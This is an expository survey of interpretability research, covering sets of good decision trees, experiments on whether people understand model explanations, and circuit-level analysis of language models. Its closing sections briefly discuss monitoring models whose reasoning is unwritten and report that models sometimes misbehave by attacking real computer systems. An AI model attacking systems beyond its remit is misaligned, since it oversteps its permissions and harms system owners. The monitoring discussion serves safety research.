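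Decision trees can change even more, because each question determines which cases reach the next. Suppose the best tree that starts with late payments makes 150 errors on 1,000 loans, and the best one that starts with debts makes 152. A few different loans in the records could reverse that order, and all the later questions might then change. Rule lists can also change. Three of the ten CORELS runs on the re-arrest data produced a different list from the other seven, although any two runs shared eight ninths of their training data.

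*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the single best tree represents the other good ones. Features were ranked by how much the trees' scores worsened when a feature was unavailable, using resampled versions of 29 datasets. Rankings based on the best tree alone agreed well with those based on the best 10,000 trees on only five datasets (a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same order). With the best 100 trees, the number rose to 17. The single tree was a more reliable guide to which features matter most than to their order, since the top five features largely matched on 19 datasets.

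### Listing all the good trees

If many trees are equally good, a program can return all of them instead of picking one. This is difficult because there are so many candidates, about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees with 20 yes-or-no features and at most four questions per path.

Arslan and colleagues' algorithm, SORTeD, produces the good trees in order, starting with the best. A tree's score is the sum of its two branches' scores, so the program keeps a sorted list of options for each branch. Suppose the two best left branches for some first question score 80 and 95, and the two best right branches score 120 and 124. The best tree with that question scores 200, and the next ones score 204, 215 and 219. The program computes further options only as needed, then compares the results for different first questions. A user can stop after any number of trees and be certain that no better tree is missing.

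SORTeD is exact but can take many hours when there are hundreds of features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAXIS, an algorithm that is much faster but may miss a few good trees. Before exploring a question, PRAXIS uses a quick method to complete both branches reasonably well, and it discards the question if the resulting tree scores above the limit (206 in the lender's example). It can lose good trees when the quick method misses a better completion, but it never returns a tree above the limit. On every dataset where Heile and colleagues could check against an exact list, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the good trees on average. It took a tenth of a second on the COMPAS data and 35 seconds on data with 472 yes-or-no features, for which SORTeD took 34 hours.

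A complete list lets people apply preferences that are hard to build into training. A lender can search it for a tree that doesn't use age, or one that splits first on late payments. Arslan and colleagues took the ten million most accurate trees for a dataset and compared the share of actual positives that each tree classified correctly in two groups of people. They then selected the trees with the best combinations of accuracy and equality between the groups.

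The list also supports firmer conclusions about features than any single tree does. In the COMPAS data, the 100 best trees became noticeably worse when they could not use the feature that records whether a person had more than three prior offences, so that feature is hard to replace. If salary and bonus can replace each other, the list will include some trees that use salary and others that use bonus. Rudin recommends estimating importance this way, from many good models fitted to many resampled versions of the data, instead of from one model.

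These algorithms require yes-or-no features, so someone has to choose thresholds for income or age beforehand. The list also contains only trees that are good on the training data. No one can read a million trees, so software filters them by conditions the user sets, and the user could choose conditions that suit the lender and not the applicants. If half of the good trees would approve an applicant, the decision still depends on which tree the lender picked.

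## Experiments on what people understand

To find out whether people understand a model or an explanation, researchers have to give it to them and test what they can do with it. A lender can count the leaves of its decision tree and compute exact SHAP scores for every applicant, and still not know whether anyone understands the tree or the scores.

### Four ways to measure understanding

Most of these experiments use one or more of four tests:

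- **Forward simulation:** a participant sees a new case and predicts the model's output.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** a participant sees a case and the model's output, then predicts the output after a change to the case, or looks for a change that would alter it.
- **Error detection:** the model makes a large mistake, and the researchers check whether the participant departs from it.
- **Decision quality:** a participant makes a decision with the model's help, and the researchers compare the result with the truth.

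A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who has learned the lender's three-weight formula can predict its scores exactly without knowing whether a late payment should lower a score by 10 points. An experienced loan officer may notice a bad decision immediately without knowing the formula.

Participants can also do well at forward simulation without knowing anything about the model. If a model is right in 90% of cases, a participant who knows the right answers will predict 90% of its outputs by giving those answers. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that sees no explanation, or plenty of cases in which the model is wrong. If the explanation is out of view during the test, participants may also predict poorly because they have forgotten it.

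Some researchers also time people's answers. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) compares response times for sets of rules that differ in length and in whether recurring combinations of conditions are named. Naming a combination shortens the rules but gives the reader another idea to keep in mind.

### Predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a small, visible model helps people, in four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Its small version used two features:

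price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The large version kept these weights and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction, so there were four versions in all. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and for typical apartments all four versions gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

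The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical US prices, in case New York prices had confused people.

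The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants typically differ from one another. The figures are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

| Measure | Groups compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Small visible model against the other three | −0.88 | −0.98 |
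| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Large visible model against the other three | +0.58 | +0.68 |
| Distance of own estimate from the model's | Small visible model against large hidden one | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| The same distance, for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms | Visible against hidden weights | −0.19 | −0.34 |

People who saw the small model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. In the first experiment, the average member of this group did better than roughly four in five of the other participants. But visible weights helped only in the small model, which had two. The large model with visible weights was harder to predict than the other three models, including those with hidden weights.

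Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely, although following it would have helped them. On typical apartments, participants with a model made better estimates than those without one, but worse than the model alone. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between the small visible model and the large hidden one, so a smaller difference may exist. Participants in that experiment reported slightly more confidence in the small visible model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

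The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured the model's influence more directly. People estimated every price before they knew that there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the small visible model and the large hidden one did not differ significantly. Labelling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no difference either. When the small and large models are pooled, showing the model's weights raised the weight of advice in this experiment by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, however, showing them moved people's estimates slightly further from the model's. The evidence therefore doesn't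 support a general effect in either direction.

### How visible weights can hide an error

The strange apartment in the last row of the table was invented, so it had no true price. The small model added $350,000 per bathroom and valued it at about $1.5 million, which is implausibly high for one bedroom and 726 square feet. In both experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this figure than those who could not. The effect is modest, but it contradicts the common expectation that transparency helps people catch mistakes.

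The results for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were less clear. It sold for $649,000, but the small model predicted $1.19 million. Seeing the model's weights did not significantly change how far people departed from its prediction, but people who saw them made worse final estimates.

In the third experiment, showing the model's weights no longer did measurable harm. Participants had already studied each apartment before the weights appeared, and they could see their own first estimate while revising it. Participants in the earlier experiments saw their guess of the model's prediction instead. Such a guess can act as an anchor that pulls later estimates towards it. People who saw the small model's weights guessed its predictions well, so when a prediction was much too high, their anchor was also too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload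 also contributed to the earlier harm, because someone busy with the weights may not notice that three bathrooms are unusual.

The fourth experiment tested this with 800 participants. It used only the small model and removed the anchor by dropping the guessing step. It included two strange apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and one of them had only 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw these apartments with a red message asking them to take the unusual combination into account. Without the message, participants who could see the model's weights again stayed closer to its excessive prices, by about 0.36 standard deviations. With the message, the gap disappeared for one apartment and shrank to about 0.16 standard deviations for the other, which was no longer statistically significant.

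This fits the overload explanation but doesn't rule out others. For example, people may have trusted a formula more because they could see it, and the message may have weakened that trust. Either way, the harm seems avoidable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, or hiding the weights until someone wants to see them.

### Early comparisons of explanation methods

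The apartment experiments varied how a linear model was presented. Other researchers compared explanations of black-box models, and their early results are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data: LIME, rules from Anchor, examples near the model's decision boundary, prototypes (typical cases) and a combination of all four.

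*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes two tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the model's outputs for new examples without explanations. In the counterfactual test, they saw an example with its true label, the model's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version. LIME clearly helped with tabular data, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. There was little clear evidence of any other benefit. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

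Other early comparisons between rules and weights conflicted. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) cites one study in which Anchor's rules made people's predictions more precise with less effort, and a large one in which people found decision trees easier to follow than logistic regression for single cases. But it also cites a text-editing study in which linear weights helped.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, added a useful control: placebo explanations made of random scores. Their 796 participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought more accurate. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Some participants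 saw the weights of a lasso or a ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its weights without setting any to zero. Others saw SHAP scores for a black box, or the placebo. They chose correctly this often:

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% |

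The random scores contained no information, yet people who saw them chose correctly 60.2% of the time in one condition. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked the model with the lower error on the screen, which was the right choice in six of the ten cases. SHAP's 69.5% was almost 20 points above chance but only nine above this placebo. In the same condition, ridge weights did worse than random scores. The number of features shown, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect. These results do not show whether people could predict either model's outputs, so they do not contradict the finding that a small visible model is easier to simulate.

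### Rules or weights

Bin Rawshan and colleagues returned to the comparison in a larger experiment with 340 participants and 27,600 trials. They trained two neural networks with six features each, one to judge the quality of wine from its chemistry and one to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Participants saw the outputs only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they could not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. Each participant received a small decision tree, a set of linear weights, or a mixture of both. They predicted the network's output in 40 trials, with feedback. In 40 more, they tried to reverse its output by changing one feature as little as possible. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

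With the tree in view, people predicted the network's output correctly in 78.7% of mushroom trials and 74.8% of wine trials, where guessing would give 50%. From memory, they scored 63.9% on both. People with weights did not do significantly worse from memory than with the weights in view. They scored 72.3% from memory on the wine data, where the relationships are closer to linear, well above the people with trees. On the less linear mushroom data, they scored 65.6% even with the weights in view, 13 points below the people with trees. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may explain part of that gap.

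Earlier interviews with 24 students suggest why rules are harder to remember. Many students who used weights ignored the exact numbers and remembered only the direction and rough strength of each feature's effect. Those who used a tree had to recall each feature, its threshold and the next question in turn, and one compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

Reversing an output was harder. On the wine data, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, while the difference on the mushroom data was not significant. The task was hard partly because both explanations were surrogates for the network. The researchers chose cases in which the surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, but that doesn't guarantee agreement after someone changes a feature. People with a tree tended to make cautious changes, probably because they remembered its thresholds,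 but the network's boundary could lie further away.

The size of the explanation made no significant difference. A tree with three levels of questions worked about as well as one with two, and six weights worked about as well as three. This suggests that small reductions in size may not help, but it doesn't refute the apartment experiments, which compared two weights with eight and used different tasks.

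The weights in this experiment described the network's behaviour over all inputs and stayed the same in every trial. SHAP or LIME would have produced new numbers for each case, which nobody could memorise in advance, so the experiment does not directly test local attribution scores. The researchers also excluded 300 people who failed a simple check of whether they understood the explanations. The accuracies therefore describe only about half of the people who took the check.

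### How correct an explanation has to be

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that looked like the output of an attribution method. They drew random wavy curves and added either a peak or a valley to each. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether the added feature was a peak or a valley. The curves had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to tell which one counted. For some participants the heatmap marked the added feature exactly, while for others it was shifted to one side and covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

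| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, people did little better than guessing, and lowering the overlap to 55% made little further difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. So two attribution methods that differ this much in faithfulness might be equally useful to people, or one might be considerably more useful.

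The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others stayed near chance. A heatmap shows only where to look, and many people never worked out what to look for. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could name the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, or they may have been unable to put the rule into words. They would pass a forward simulation test but fail a test that asked them to state the rule.

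People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% in the group with 55% overlap. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing them, as the ratings that Hase and Bansal collected also showed.

The experiment used no real attribution method, and real methods may make other kinds of error. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

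### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes programs trained to stand in for participants. The researchers compared them with the human results of Hase and Bansal and with new online studies, and found that the programs did relatively well with explanations that helped people and relatively badly with those that did not. In more recent studies, researchers give a language model an explanation and ask it to predict what another model will do.

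These judges may respond to explanations very differently from people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict the language model GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models that judged explanations from GPT-4 and two other models gained far more accuracy, about 15 percentage points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one. On the questions people answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

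The explanations in that study were free text, which satisfies neither criterion. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such text with feature attributions. A judge saw a passage and a model's answer to one question about it, then predicted the model's answer to another. Telling the judge which sentence had most influenced the first answer raised its exact matches by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential word instead made almost no difference. The model's own step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24 points.

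But reasoning from a different model helped too. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers and an average of 18 when it predicted other models' answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the question, and a smaller part from information about the model.

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* showed that language models can exploit the loophole in forward simulation. Given a description of a classification task and the class names, but no examples or explanations, they predicted a classifier's outputs with more than 70% accuracy on several datasets. The researchers had made sure that the classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a language model that always chose the correct class would have scored only 50%. Models that scored above 70% must therefore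 have predicted more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They could presumably do this because the same cases were hard for both them and the classifier.

Explanations, including LIME scores, added little to this. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation listed words like "dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for a dentist, while another listed words like "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against one. The judge's average score was 0.712 with either explanation. Explanations helped most clearly on a harder task with easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance, so the results do not prove that judges ignore explanations altogether.

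Hiding the class names, so that the judge has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1", stops it from solving the task directly, but it can still use the explanation to find out which class is which. An explanation that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon" scored higher than every real method tested, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. A good score from a language model is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

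### The evidence for each criterion

The human studies support parsimony mainly as an aid to predicting a model's output, and only when people can see or remember the model and its form suits the data. The apartment experiments found no matching improvement in decisions. The support for attribution is less consistent. LIME helped with tabular data, SHAP clearly beat a placebo in one of two conditions, and correct heatmaps helped fewer than half of the people who saw them predict well. These experiments can't settle which criterion serves people better, because none of them gave one group a readable model and another group SHAP scores for an equally accurate black box, then set both the same simulation task.

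Nearly all the participants were lay people who spent less than an hour on the task and had nothing at stake. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day will eventually know it by heart, which would remove much of the difficulty of remembering rules. A doctor may spot a strange case without a red message. Experts might also make better use of attribution scores, or trust them too much. The models were also small, with 2 to 27 features in the experiments on prices, wine and mushrooms, so we can learn little from the results about how people would cope with hundreds.

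Participants in the experiments also judged one case after another, whereas a developer or an auditor can study the model itself before anyone uses it. The doctors and researchers who worked on pneumonia found the asthma rule that way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their strange apartments in a similar way, using the same weights that seem to have distracted their participants. They could see that the model added $350,000 to the price for every bathroom, so they knew where it would fail.

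## Applying the two criteria to large neural networks

Neither criterion applies unchanged to a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Such a model can have 32 billion parameters. Reading them at one per second would take about a thousand years, so parsimony seems unattainable.

Attribution has a different problem because the inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words and mean little by themselves. An analyst can compute SHAP scores or integrated gradients for them. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a good model completes with "Austin", the scores can divide the credit among "capital", "state" and "Dallas". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, but "Texas" is not in the prompt, so the scores can't show whether the model took that step.

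Researchers have therefore applied both criteria inside the network. They mostly work with internal features (directions in the network's activation space) rather than input variables.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). An attribution graph explains one output for one prompt. The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its neurons transform the information at each token. Credit assigned to neurons can be hard to read, because some neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. One in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The method therefore has four steps:

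1. The researchers train a large set of internal features to reproduce what the neurons contribute. A penalty keeps nearly all of these features inactive on any one prompt.
2. For the chosen prompt, they hold the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the network's rescaling factors at the values the original model computed. Wherever the internal features fail to reproduce the neurons, they add a correction term, so that the final output matches the original exactly.
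3. They calculate how much each active internal feature contributes to each later one and to the output.
4. They prune the graph by deleting the parts that contribute little to the output, then group similar internal features by hand.

The third step is simple because of the second. With attention held constant, the input to an internal feature is a weighted sum, so each contribution is an activation times a weight. Suppose an internal feature that promotes the answer "Austin" receives input from two others. One represents Texas, with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.9, and the other represents naming a capital, with an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.6. If the correction term is −0.2, the total is 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 2.5. Shapley values and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give the same contributions, because the sum has no interactions to divide. Researchers now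 make the disputed choices earlier, when they decide what counts as an internal feature and what to hold constant.

For the Dallas prompt, the graph included internal features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by replacing the activations for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the graph alone, because it shows that changing the intermediate step changes the answer.

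Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts. Even in those cases, they thought they had captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Correction terms make the totals right but have no interpretable meaning, so credit assigned to them remains unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* reports that without these terms, a network built from internal features chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases.

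Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out two more gaps in attribution graphs. The graphs do not fully explain why an attention head attends to one token and not another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Researchers also get clean graphs only for one prompt at a time, because the weights between internal features are noisy when all prompts are considered together. An attribution graph is therefore a local explanation, like a list of SHAP scores.

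Replacing activations with sparse internal features can also lose much more of a model's ability than the usual measures suggest. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq (2024) estimated this loss for sparse autoencoders, an earlier way to find internal features. Inserting one at a single layer typically made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is two years old and does not apply directly to attribution graphs. More generally, he argued that the same increase in prediction error represents a much greater loss of ability in a good model than in a poor one.

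A sparse autoencoder finds one set of internal features that reconstructs a model's activations well, but Joshi and colleagues note that this does not prove the set is unique. Similarly, if deleting a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, the circuit has an effect but may not be the only mechanism involved. Automatic scores for how well a description fits an internal feature can also be high even for random structure.

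### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied parsimony to the network's weights. They trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with a dense network, in which nearly all weights could be non-zero, and gradually kept fewer of them. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

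They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string that opens with a double quotation mark should end with a double or a single one. For each task, another program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. A circuit is made of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. The program removed a node by freezing it at its average activation over the training data. At any level of performance, circuits in the sparse models had on average about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well.

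The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 edges in total, including those this task does not use, which is few enough to check them all.

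A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and predicts two if the average is above a threshold. In a simplified example, a nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens gives 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets among a hundred tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. They also caused an error in the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. Counterfactual simulation is the task of finding a change that alters the output, and in the worst case attribution scores for input features can do no better than chance at it.

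Gao and colleagues also tried to build circuits from the nodes with the highest gradient-based attribution scores. Their search program found much smaller circuits at every level of performance, so attribution was a poor way to find parsimonious circuits here. This makes sense because attribution scores each node separately, while the smallest sufficient circuit depends on which nodes work together.

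The evidence for readable circuits is narrower than the figure of one sixteenth suggests. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit's 6 main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

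Freezing a node at its average is also a lenient test of whether the circuit can do without it. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that replaces the node's activation with values from other inputs and also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuits do not fully pass it. To guard against circuits that merely look sufficient, the researchers also did the reverse and removed only the circuit's nodes, which severely damaged performance on the task.

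The main drawback of sparse models is reduced capability. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but cannot easily skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they expect such models never to match the best dense ones. The small loss of accuracy from using readable models on tables therefore can't be used to estimate how much capability they lose on language.

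Some researchers hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at each layer. The sparse model thus serves as a surrogate that must match the dense model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

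A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it tested. The zero weights need no explanation. In Lipton's terms, this is evidence that the sparse models are decomposable, but with millions of weights they are still not simulatable.

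### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in a network that someone has already trained. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). In a dense network, one weight may serve several purposes. A weight of 0.8 might consist of 0.5 that helps to close quotation marks and 0.3 that helps to count brackets. The method therefore writes the network's entire set of weights as a sum of components:

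W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions. They must be faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights. Only a few should be needed for any one input, so that the network gives nearly the same output without the others. Each should also be simple, for example by affecting only a few directions in the activations.

The first condition removes the need for a correction term, a weakness of attribution graphs, because the decomposition must account for all of the original weights. But any arbitrary way of dividing the weights would meet this condition, so the other two have to identify a decomposition that corresponds to how the network works.

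This method uses attribution to achieve parsimony. For each input, it scores the components with gradients, runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones, and penalises any difference from the original output. If the scores are inaccurate, it may keep the wrong components. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, learns to predict which components are unnecessary for each input, then tests those predictions by removing random amounts of those components. The first experiments used small artificial networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so they could check the results, but these experiments did not show how well the method would work on a large language model.

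### A small model and a short description

Gao and colleagues made the model itself sparse, while researchers using parameter decomposition look for a short description of a model that stays large. These two aims can differ greatly in terms of description length, which Gambhir and colleagues used as a rough measure of interpretability.

A network with 10 million weights of 16 bits each takes 160 million bits to write down. A sparse network with the same number of non-zero weights, scattered among 10 billion possible positions, takes about 114 million bits more, because the description must also include where those weights are. Doubling the number of positions adds roughly one more bit for each non-zero weight. Yet Gao and colleagues found that increasing the number of positions while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant made models both more capable and easier to interpret. This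 change lengthens the description of the whole model but shortens the description of what it does on a single task. Specifying nine edges and their values in the sparse network above takes only about 425 bits.

Parameter decomposition also allows a short explanation of each prediction, though the description of the whole network may be very long. If a network has 1,000 components and an input uses ten, naming those ten takes about 78 bits. A reader also needs a description of all 1,000 components, but only has to consult ten entries to follow one prediction. Similarly, a decision tree can have a million leaves while each path through it is short.

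Brevity alone is not enough, because a description also has to be right. One way to count both is to add the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a model gives a million yes-or-no answers, about evenly split, so that listing them takes a million bits:

| Explanation | Its own length | Answers it gets right | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 1,000 bits | 90% | 469,000 bits | 470,000 bits |
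| Longer rule | 100,000 bits | 99% | 81,000 bits | 181,000 bits |

The longer rule gives the shorter complete description. This is the same kind of trade-off as minimising errors plus λ times size, but here both parts are measured in bits, so there is no λ to choose. By this measure, a small attribution graph with large correction terms is less parsimonious than its size suggests.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression but add two qualifications. First, an explanation has to be a compression that people can use; a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it. Second, an explanation has to match more than the model's outputs. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the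 extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

For example, a network with a million parameters might output whether an odd number of its input bits are 1. This one-line rule predicts every output, but the network could compute it by counting all the 1s or by flipping a single stored value for each 1 in the input. A description that distinguishes these mechanisms is longer than the rule. The difference may matter on inputs longer than any in the training data, where one mechanism could fail and the other succeed.

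A large language model may have no short and complete description. Facts such as the capitals of countries do not follow from a general rule, so a complete description of a model that can recall a million unrelated facts has to include them in some form. This argument does not apply to skills that generalise to new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that without it, trying to explain the mechanisms is hopeless. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

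### Partial explanations instead of a complete account

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

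Difficulty is only part of the reason. People who monitor language models usually read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also wants to find out why its models sometimes misbehave, for example by attacking real computer systems. An investigator who asks what led to one such action needs a reliable answer about that case, not a map of the entire network.

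Translating internal activations into text has been easier. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders, which compress activations into readable text and then reconstruct the activations from that text. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts from a network's intermediate layers, using one linear map per layer built from gradients averaged over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and mostly ignores those whose gradients give poor readings. In their tests, this version was better at finding the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, such as Texas in the Dallas example.

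Tools that describe a model's internal state in words satisfy neither criterion. Their descriptions do not divide the output among its causes, and they leave the model as large as before. A description may also sound plausible but misrepresent the state. Anthropic uses such tools as a basis for monitors that run while its models are in use, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

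Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems and measure progress by experiment. Joshi and colleagues warn that a method chosen this way may succeed on one measurable task but fail under new conditions. They recommend stating which causal claim a result supports, so that others can judge when the result should carry over.

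### Whether neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding networks from their own parts. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the reason for introducing separate internal features. Many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have too few neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence and that a neuron usually starts with one function and gains related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together.

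Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. Cammarata says that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job, and he presents his view as a working hypothesis.

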